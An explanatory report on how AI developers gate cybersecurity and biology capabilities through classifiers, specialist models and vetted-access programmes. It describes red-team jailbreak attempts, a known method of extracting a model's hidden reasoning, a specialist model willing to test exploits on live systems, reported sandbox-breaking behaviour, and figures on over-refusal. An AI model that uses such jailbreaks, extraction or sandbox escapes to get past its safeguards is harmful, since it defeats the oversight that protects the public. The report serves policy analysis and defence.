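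The new rule also changed which searches were blocked. In July, Anthropic had tried to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. From September, Fable 5.1 could look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that most software ships as. Defenders usually have the source code of their own programs and attackers often don't, so Anthropic treats searching binaries as more commonly an offensive technique. The new rule is probably easier to apply, because a classifier can recognise a binary more easily than it can judge how hard a flaw is to find. It offers less protection for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too.

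Anthropic's tests suggest that letting Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities added little to what the public could already do with Opus 5. In one test, the models looked for flaws in fully patched open-source software without hints about where to look. Mythos 5.1 found at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. The models differed much more at writing exploits. In a test based on flaws in an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Exploit writing, where the restricted model has the most to add, stayed blocked in Fable 5.1, as did penetration testing.

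Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement of one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. The price of both fell to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The 55% can't be multiplied with the earlier 60% to get the total reduction since June, because the earlier figure measured interventions per Claude Code session, not blocked requests.

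Fewer interruptions also help to sell a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the September launch could mark a new approach, in which developers have to address customers' complaints as well as offer a more intelligent model. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to narrow its safeguards, which makes outside tests of their strength more important.

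### What the red teams found

Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, government bodies and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total red teaming it, or trying to get past its defences, according to Anthropic. They did not find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

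Three outside companies tested Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, it got one by also using a weaker AI model. Anthropic predicts that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own, which would mean that Fable added little. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask Fable 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

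Anthropic summarizes these results as no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is a narrower claim than finding no jailbreak. Its draft severity scale is based on how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it requires and how easily someone could discover it. The same output can therefore become less serious over time. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021 but would now score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

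The tests are encouraging, but 74 hours is short compared with the time a well-funded criminal group could put in. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone can use them at scale.

### How much weaker is the public version?

On most work, Fable and Mythos perform almost identically. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap was wider in September on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Because the tests differ, the smaller gap in November is not evidence that the safeguards had become less intrusive.

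The versions differ most in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 gives only the restricted model's scores. Anthropic compared the two directly in June. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* interprets the chart as showing that Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on the Firefox test, while Fable 5 scored zero. But Anthropic had set Fable to block flagged requests outright for that comparison. When a request is flagged, most customers get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, so their results should be close to that model's.

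Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 helps users no more with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, based on tests in which the classifiers consistently fired. The conclusion is reasonable for attacks, but it does not cover searching source code for flaws, which Fable 5.1 now does itself.

### Training a variant to refuse less: GPT-5.6-Cyber

At its Daybreak Blue access level, OpenAI also lets approved defenders use GPT-5.6 Sol, its public model, without the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Sol can still refuse requests because of its training. For work it refuses, the Daybreak Red level offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training Sol further.

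OpenAI's completion rates for advanced security requests also cover its previous security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of the refusals on these requests came from the model's training. Daybreak Blue may still be useful for the defensive work OpenAI intends it for, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, because the filters can block that work by mistake. The test consisted of riskier requests than these.

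These percentages measure willingness, not skill, so a model that could write an excellent exploit but always declined would score zero. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. In OpenAI's examples, the public GPT-5.5 would not build a working demonstration of a published flaw, but the same model with looser safeguards for vetted defenders built one. That version declined to try the exploit on a live system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to. Security researchers still complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too much, so OpenAI reduced refusals further in its successor.

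OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber in particular skills, with mixed results. It was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on the test that rewarded detailed reports and on ExploitBench, a harder test in which the models had to build an exploit for V8, the part of Chrome that runs web code, with more of the software's defences switched on. Sol performed best on ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI's results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reported that the specialist outperformed OpenAI's other models at every task. Defenders whose requests Sol will accept may be better off with it, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Sol.

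When a model refuses fewer requests, the systems around it have to provide more of the protection. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that the enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out, and advises them to keep security work away from sensitive live systems.

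Anthropic's method is more flexible, because the company can lift or restore one set of safeguards for a customer without training anything, while OpenAI has to train, test and run a second model. But Anthropic's method makes theft more serious. The classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. If Sol's weights were stolen, the model would still refuse the requests it was trained to refuse, although further training could remove those refusals.

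### Fine-tuning a small model: Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

In July 2026, Google fine-tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash for security work and restricted access to the resulting model, Flash Cyber. The original stayed on general sale. Because the two models have different weights, jailbreaking the original cannot unlock skills that Flash Cyber gained from fine-tuning, whereas a successful jailbreak of Fable could unlock skills that Fable already has.

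A small model costs less to run than a large one, so defenders can search the same code more times on the same budget. But if modest extra training can turn a small general model into a useful security specialist, other people can try the same with a comparable model whose weights they have downloaded, which could make it harder for Google to keep the skill scarce. They would need suitable training examples and the expertise to use them, which may be harder to obtain than the model.

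Google soon moved closer to the other two companies' approach, citing looser safeguards as its reason for restricting Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber in September. The name "Cyber" is therefore a poor guide to how a model differs from the public one, since it can mean more skill, fewer refusals, looser filters or some mixture of these.

### Why developers block distillation

Fable's classifiers protect only the copy that Anthropic runs, so Anthropic also tries to block distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. These campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. When Fable's classifiers flag a request as part of such a campaign, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so the copier gets only a weaker model's answer.

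With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a further defence to protect the model's reasoning. A record of how a model worked through a problem can be more useful for training than the answer alone. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the transcript of Claude's thinking. Anthropic says this blocks a common and publicly documented way of extracting that thinking. To avoid disrupting customers' software, Anthropic exempted existing accounts until future models, so copiers who already had an account could still use the technique for a while.

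The safety argument for blocking distillation is strongest for general abilities. Fable's cyber classifiers should already keep most exploit writing out of the answers a copier collects, so a copied model would have to develop that skill from its general coding ability or from other training. A Mythos customer with the cyber safeguards lifted could collect answers containing exploits directly, so Anthropic has to rely much more on having chosen those customers well.

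## Who is admitted to the restricted cybersecurity programmes?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a programme that gives vetted defenders looser safeguards, a stronger security model or both. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, and Google admits only organisations. Anthropic lists the certificates and documents it will accept. OpenAI and Google publish broader criteria, so their applicants have less idea whether they will qualify.

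The table gives the rules as of around the start of December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak and Google DeepMind's page on Fairwind. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Reverse engineering means working out, without the source code, how a finished program operates.

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind |
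|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Defense: individuals and organisations on paid plans. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only | Blue: adults and organisations. Red: organisations only | Google Cloud customers, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and core technology platforms |
| Proof required | Photo ID or business registration; for Red Team, also evidence of professional testing | Identity check; details of the applicant's security skills and planned work | Background check on the organisation's security history and ethical record |
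| Permitted work | Defense: incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws. Red Team: authorised penetration testing, writing exploits. Specialized: authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Blue: code review, malware analysis, checking patches. Red: advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research |
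| Security conditions | Defense: multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly. Higher tiers: also controls on devices, networks and staff | Individuals: hardware security keys. Red: single sign-on and multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login; internal security teams only; records of employees' use |
| Seat limit | Defense: none by default. Red Team: 75. Specialized: 25 | None published | None published |
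| Review time | Defense: two days. Red Team: two weeks, currently longer. Specialized: no target | None published | "As soon as we can" |

### Anthropic's Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access

Defense Access is for people who protect systems, such as company security teams, maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. It does not cover developing exploits. An individual applicant shows a passport or similar document, describes their work and may have to take a live selfie. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, with cyber safeguards that vary by tier. A bug bounty hunter with an ordinary paid subscription can therefore apply for a successor to the model that Anthropic gave to only about 50 organisations in April.

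Red Team Access does cover it, along with authorised penetration testing and building attack tools. A red team attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. A company with its own red team has to document its security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader, give the team's rough size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Finally, it has to demonstrate the team's skill with certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

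A testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Specialized Access is for teams that test aircraft operating systems, power grids, transfers between banks and similar systems. They must show they have permission to test these systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure.

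The seat limits apply to people, including administrators who may never use the model. In Claude Console, the website where API customers manage their accounts, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Only members of the team named in the application can have a Red Team or Specialized seat.

Anthropic will tighten the login rules for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Until then, members need some form of multi-factor login, and their API keys must expire within seven days. An API key is a long password used by a program, and anyone who copies it can use the account until the key expires or is cancelled. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key that will not work on a fake website. Anthropic recommends that customers'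 programs switch to workload identity federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential.

Red Team and Specialized members already need phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks. The stricter conditions make sense for these tiers because someone who took over a member's account could ask for working exploits.

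### OpenAI's Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak Blue began in August with looser safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has since reserved looser safeguards on most of its newer models for Daybreak Red.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
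| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue member can still use GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model refuses the same security requests from them as from any other customer. Blue approval has therefore become less valuable, although OpenAI hasn't taken anything away from existing members. Individuals lose most, because they can't apply for Red. In August, OpenAI described both levels as open to approved individuals, but by the end of November it offered Red only to organisations, with a few exceptions. Astra's Critical rating, which OpenAI assigned in September, may partly explain the change.

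OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating. Only some Red customers could use the model at launch (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). For now, an organisation needs Red approval and then separate approval for this model. OpenAI must also verify the organisation's security setup, and it accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* adds that Red organisations must use single sign-on, which routes every employee's login through one system that the employer controls.

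OpenAI tells customers that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. It considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This last criterion presumably favours a company whose software many others rely on over one that protects only itself.

### A penetration-testing firm with two certified testers

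A hypothetical firm has been in business for three years and employs two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security. The firm itself has no accreditation and has never received a CVE credit. All its work is for clients.

A security-testing firm can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access with an API or Enterprise account, but not with the cheaper Team plan. It must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, certificates for at least two testers, and one document from the past 12 months. That document can be a client reference, a redacted test report or a redacted statement of work, which sets out what a client has hired the firm to do. The firm must also meet the tier's security conditions, which could be harder for a two-person firm than for a bank with an IT department.

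Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says demand is currently slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can get that in about two days and use it while it waits. It would also need separate approval, which takes about a week, before using Claude on its clients' systems. If it waited for Red Team Access before requesting that approval, the process would take at least three weeks. Meeting every requirement doesn't guarantee admission, but a rejected firm keeps any lower tier it has received and can reapply after seven days.

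The firm could apply to OpenAI for Blue or Red access as a business. It would probably need Red, because GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses most advanced security work under Blue. OpenAI may ask about the firm's security skills, its planned work and the account it will use. OpenAI does not say whether two certified testers are enough or how long the firm would wait.

The rules on client work are also harder to interpret. Members may test systems that they have explicit permission to test, but may not use Daybreak for customers. OpenAI directs companies that serve customers to a partner programme, reviews their expressions of interest and contacts those whose work is a good fit. Before its first job, the firm would be wise to settle with OpenAI whether it may use Daybreak for client work. It could seek approval for GPT-6 Cyber only once it had Red.

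To apply to Google, the firm would first have to become a Google Cloud customer and then contact its account team. Google would check the firm's security history and ethical record, but publishes no minimum number of testers or list of certificates. Flynn does not name small testing firms among the priority groups for early access, although the programme admits some cybersecurity companies. Google gives no waiting time and promises a response only to eligible applicants. It limits access to members' internal security teams, so the firm should also ask whether it may test clients' systems.

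Anthropic's process suits this firm best, mainly because the firm can tell before applying whether it meets the minimum. But if one of the two testers left before then, the firm would need another credential, such as a CVE credit for reporting a flaw.

### Project Glasswing, April to October 2026

Anthropic chose the first members of its programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The other organisations Anthropic admitted in April build or maintain critical software. It offered members up to $100 million in usage credits, so price was not much of an obstacle at first. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme.

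Organisations outside the programme spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic declined to name them, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported, so outsiders could not check whom it had chosen.

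Anthropic chose members according to how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate a few places, since fixing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing had reached 0.1% of them.

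To reach more of them, Anthropic needed a process that did not require it to pick each member. It already had the Cyber Verification Program, which until August had offered reduced safeguards only on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic relaunched the programme on 6 October with its current three tiers and added Mythos 5.1.

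Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without reapplying for the current models. Anthropic admitted a company to Glasswing because its software was important, but a similar company applying in December has to show that it does high-risk testing of critical systems. The difference is understandable as a way to avoid interrupting work in progress, but it means some organisations hold the highest tier because they joined early.

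### OpenAI's scheme, from pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI began by admitting individuals. On 5 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Security professionals who verified their identity would encounter fewer safeguards, and researchers who wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

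On 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. This was how many it intended to admit, and it did not say how many had already passed the checks. The figures can't be compared directly with Glasswing's 200 members, because one member could be a company with a large security department. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) introduced the first participating organisations, which ranged from open-source security teams to large companies.

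OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justified the April expansion on principle, saying that OpenAI did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

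The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was less impressed. Users could reduce friction by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. But they still had to fill in a separate Google Form to get OpenAI's best security tools, including the new GPT-5.4-Cyber. Willison did not think this was very different from Project Glasswing.

The two programmes did differ in April, because any verified member could ask OpenAI for the stronger model, whereas Anthropic had picked most of Glasswing's members. But Willison was right about the decision that mattered most to a security researcher, because OpenAI had objective criteria for the lower level of access and used its own judgement for the higher one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as another limited preview, and its rules for GPT-6 Cyber now require two approvals. Anthropic has meanwhile opened its strongest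 model family to individual applicants, and by December it offered them more than OpenAI did, although it had started with the more exclusive programme.

### What do the checks establish?

A photo ID and a live selfie can confirm an applicant's identity. A company email address and a business registration number help link them to an employer, and a certificate shows that they have passed an exam. None of these can show what they intend to do with the model. When OpenAI launched its pilot, it gave the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker.

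Many of the other conditions rely on the applicant's own statements. An organisation applying for Red Team Access attests that it carries out background checks and controls its staff's devices. An in-house team confirms that someone will authorise every test, including tests it hasn't yet planned. Anthropic's software can enforce some conditions directly. It keeps a Claude Console workspace inactive until its API keys and other settings meet the requirements, but those settings don't show whether a system's owner has agreed to an attack.

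Identity checks can still deter misuse. Investigators can trace a criminal who passes one under their real name, and that person can't easily return under another name after losing access. The checks are much less effective against someone who takes over an approved account, which is why the companies are tightening their login rules. They also don't expose dishonest employees of approved companies. Seat limits and named teams reduce the number of employees with access, though 75 is still a lot of people to trust.

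OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that a user sets. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told Johnson that customers feared a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in while testing their own company. This training makes the model less likely to enter the wrong system by accident, but it gives less protection against a user who lies about which systems they have permission to attack.

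The companies therefore keep checking members after admitting them. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, so it can look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access if it finds a violation. Google relies partly on members' own records of use. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added more monitoring for rule-breaking and more frequent check-ins between the model and the company when a user requests something high-risk. A check before the model answers can prevent harm, while withdrawing access afterwards can stop further requests but leaves the user with any exploit they have already saved.

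An honest applicant can also fail for reasons unrelated to their intentions. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. In July, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and explained how they could appeal.

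Monitoring creates a risk for the defenders too. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* pointed out that OpenAI would be able to see which flaws its top-tier users were studying and in which systems. Anyone who stole those records could use them to find unpatched flaws. In late October, OpenAI also told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some objected that they would be helping to train a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

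## How is access to biology models restricted?

Developers restrict the use of their models for biology more tightly than for cybersecurity. By December 2026 anyone could ask Claude Fable to look for flaws in source code, and a bug bounty hunter could apply for access to Claude Mythos. In biology, OpenAI offered its specialist models only to organisations and university labs, and the version of Fable that Anthropic released in September still passed professional research questions to a weaker model.

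Developers rely more on blocking misuse in biology than in software security, mainly because a new pathogen is much harder to counter than a software flaw. A software maker can often patch a flaw within days, so a head start of a few months is worth a lot to defenders. Scientists responding to a new pathogen have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and get it to people. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. A head start still helps, and OpenAI has a scheme called Rosalind Biodefense for people who work on preparedness, but nobody can vaccinate a population in advance against every pathogen that someone might design.

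The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for certain laboratory research. It states that the potential benefits of this research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do it in any country under any circumstances. An outright ban makes less sense for research into software flaws, because finding a flaw is also the first step in fixing it.

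Most biology falls well outside that category, but harmless and harmful work can look alike. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

### Fable's biology safeguards

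Anthropic's biology safeguards were once much narrower. IntuitionLabs dates the company's stricter protections to the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company was trying to stop only the most harmful misuses. Anthropic also exempted some users from the classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. It therefore had a small restricted tier for biology almost a year before Project Glasswing.

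By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so most questions about biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

AI researchers objected to the restriction at once, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep a copy for 30 days. This is a serious problem because Anthropic justifies the restriction by what the model can do, which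 the restriction makes harder for outsiders to check.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. Staff rewrote the rules for which content it should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Fable could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology.

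The August description applied the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it described the figure as a reduction in how often the safeguards fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is accurate, most of what the original classifier caught was material Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. Neither description gives the number of fallbacks before or after the change, so a doctor can't tell from them how often Fable will still hand over a question.

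Professional biologists gained much less. Fable continued to redirect questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 answers the redirected biology questions, and it is a newer model than the substitute security researchers get.

The restriction also limited how scientists could use Anthropic's research support. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published on 27 August, offered plans for academic labs and up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could use only Opus-class models for their research. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* told applicants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

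### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Members can use Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The other safeguards stay in place, so a drug company's researchers can ask about molecular design but cannot use the same approval to get software exploits.

The programme is more cautious than Anthropic's original plan. In June, the company intended to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of approved researchers. By September, it was instead offering safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities". Approved researchers still face some biology safeguards, though fewer than the public.

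Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by 27 August. In September, R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. Anthropic said at the time that it was working with the government to admit more partners, including some abroad. Anthropic invited life sciences researchers to apply when it released Mythos 5.2 in November.

Confidentiality may be a problem for some applicants. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and a company may not want anyone else to hold records of an unpatented compound. Anthropic is introducing a system that would run the safety checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud account. Until it is available, eligible members of the cyber programme can keep an existing zero data retention agreement for Mythos 5.2, but members of the life sciences programme cannot.

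### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI built a separate family of models for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first on 16 April as a research preview for business customers in the United States. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported that Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, said the company limited access to get as much use as possible from the model while reducing the risk of misuse.

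OpenAI set three criteria for admission:

- **Beneficial use:** the organisation does legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit.
- **Governance and safety oversight:** it has rules and controls to comply with the law and prevent misuse.
- **Controlled access:** it limits the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed system.

Two of the three criteria concern how an institution runs itself, which may explain why OpenAI does not admit individuals. A single researcher can prove their identity but has no oversight department. The criteria are also broad. A drug company can be fairly confident of meeting them, but a start-up with four employees would have to guess how much governance is enough.

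OpenAI made part of the package free to everyone. The Life Sciences research plugin connects Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, and works with OpenAI's ordinary models. A student can use it to look up a protein's structure or search the literature. In June, OpenAI opened a second plugin, for analysing genetic sequencing data, to all Codex users. Approved organisations can run both plugins with GPT-Rosalind.

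At first, the restricted model was only slightly better than the public one. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compared the June version with the public GPT-5.5 on three of the company's own tests. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, and 21.6% against 20.4% on long analyses of genetic data. The gap was wider on help with laboratory work, at 63.2% against 55.8%. Both models failed most of the time on the first two tests, where a scientist without approval to use GPT-Rosalind gave up little.

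The June announcement also extended access to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI ended the research preview on 11 September, and published prices, which vary by model, took effect on 5 October. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers that require separate approval. The table compares these tiers with Anthropic's programme as of late 2026.

| | GPT-Rosalind Discovery | GPT-Rosalind Research | Life Sciences Verification Program |
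|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Rosalind 5.5 | GPT-6 Rosalind Research; GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Intended work | Reviewing literature, analysing data, planning experiments | Frontier biological research | Professional research and development |
| Biology safeguards | A set specific to this tier, with stricter monitoring than Research | A separate set for this tier | Looser than the public version |
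| Price | Existing Rosalind 5.5 rates | Separate rates for GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Mythos 5.2: $8 in and $40 out per million tokens |

GPT-6 Rosalind Research, the newest model, is open to a limited set of organisations with Research approval. An authorised member applies for the organisation and describes the planned research and its intended use. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator of the organisation's account accepts the terms and prices. The organisation then chooses which of its employees can select the model.

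University labs in the United States can apply for GPT-Rosalind through an academic plan that includes free seats. The head of the lab applies, and approval covers only that lab. The plan doesn't include API access, so a lab that wants to build the model into its own software needs a different agreement. Organisations with API access may use it only for internal research, not in products for customers.

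### What the capability tests found

The two developers' tests give some idea of what public users go without and why the companies are worried. Both companies worked with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies. Dyno supplied unpublished data, so the models could not have learned the answers during training.

Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. Scientists use this type of virus to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained the models for this task, but its Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated protein language models, which are AI systems trained specifically on proteins.

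Better predictions could help scientists choose which gene therapies to develop. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test only partly supports that concern, because shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and making a working virus takes much more than a correct prediction. But a general model beat specialist systems without special training, so developers can't assume that a model is safe in biology just because it wasn't trained specifically for it.

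OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind on Dyno's data on RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. The model had to predict what RNA sequences would do and then produce sequences of its own. Compared with 57 earlier scores from human experts, it ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for producing sequences. OpenAI counted the best of ten submissions, which gives the model an advantage if the experts had fewer attempts.

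Anthropic's largest reported gain was in designing protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding to a target to block it, activate it or deliver something to it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 access to open-source design tools and sent its designs to two outside organisations for laboratory testing. Nearly 50% of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15% in the field. At those rates, a lab would need about 10 designs to get five working binders, instead of 33 to 50. The comparison is approximate because some targets are harder than others and the typical rate comes from other people's projects.

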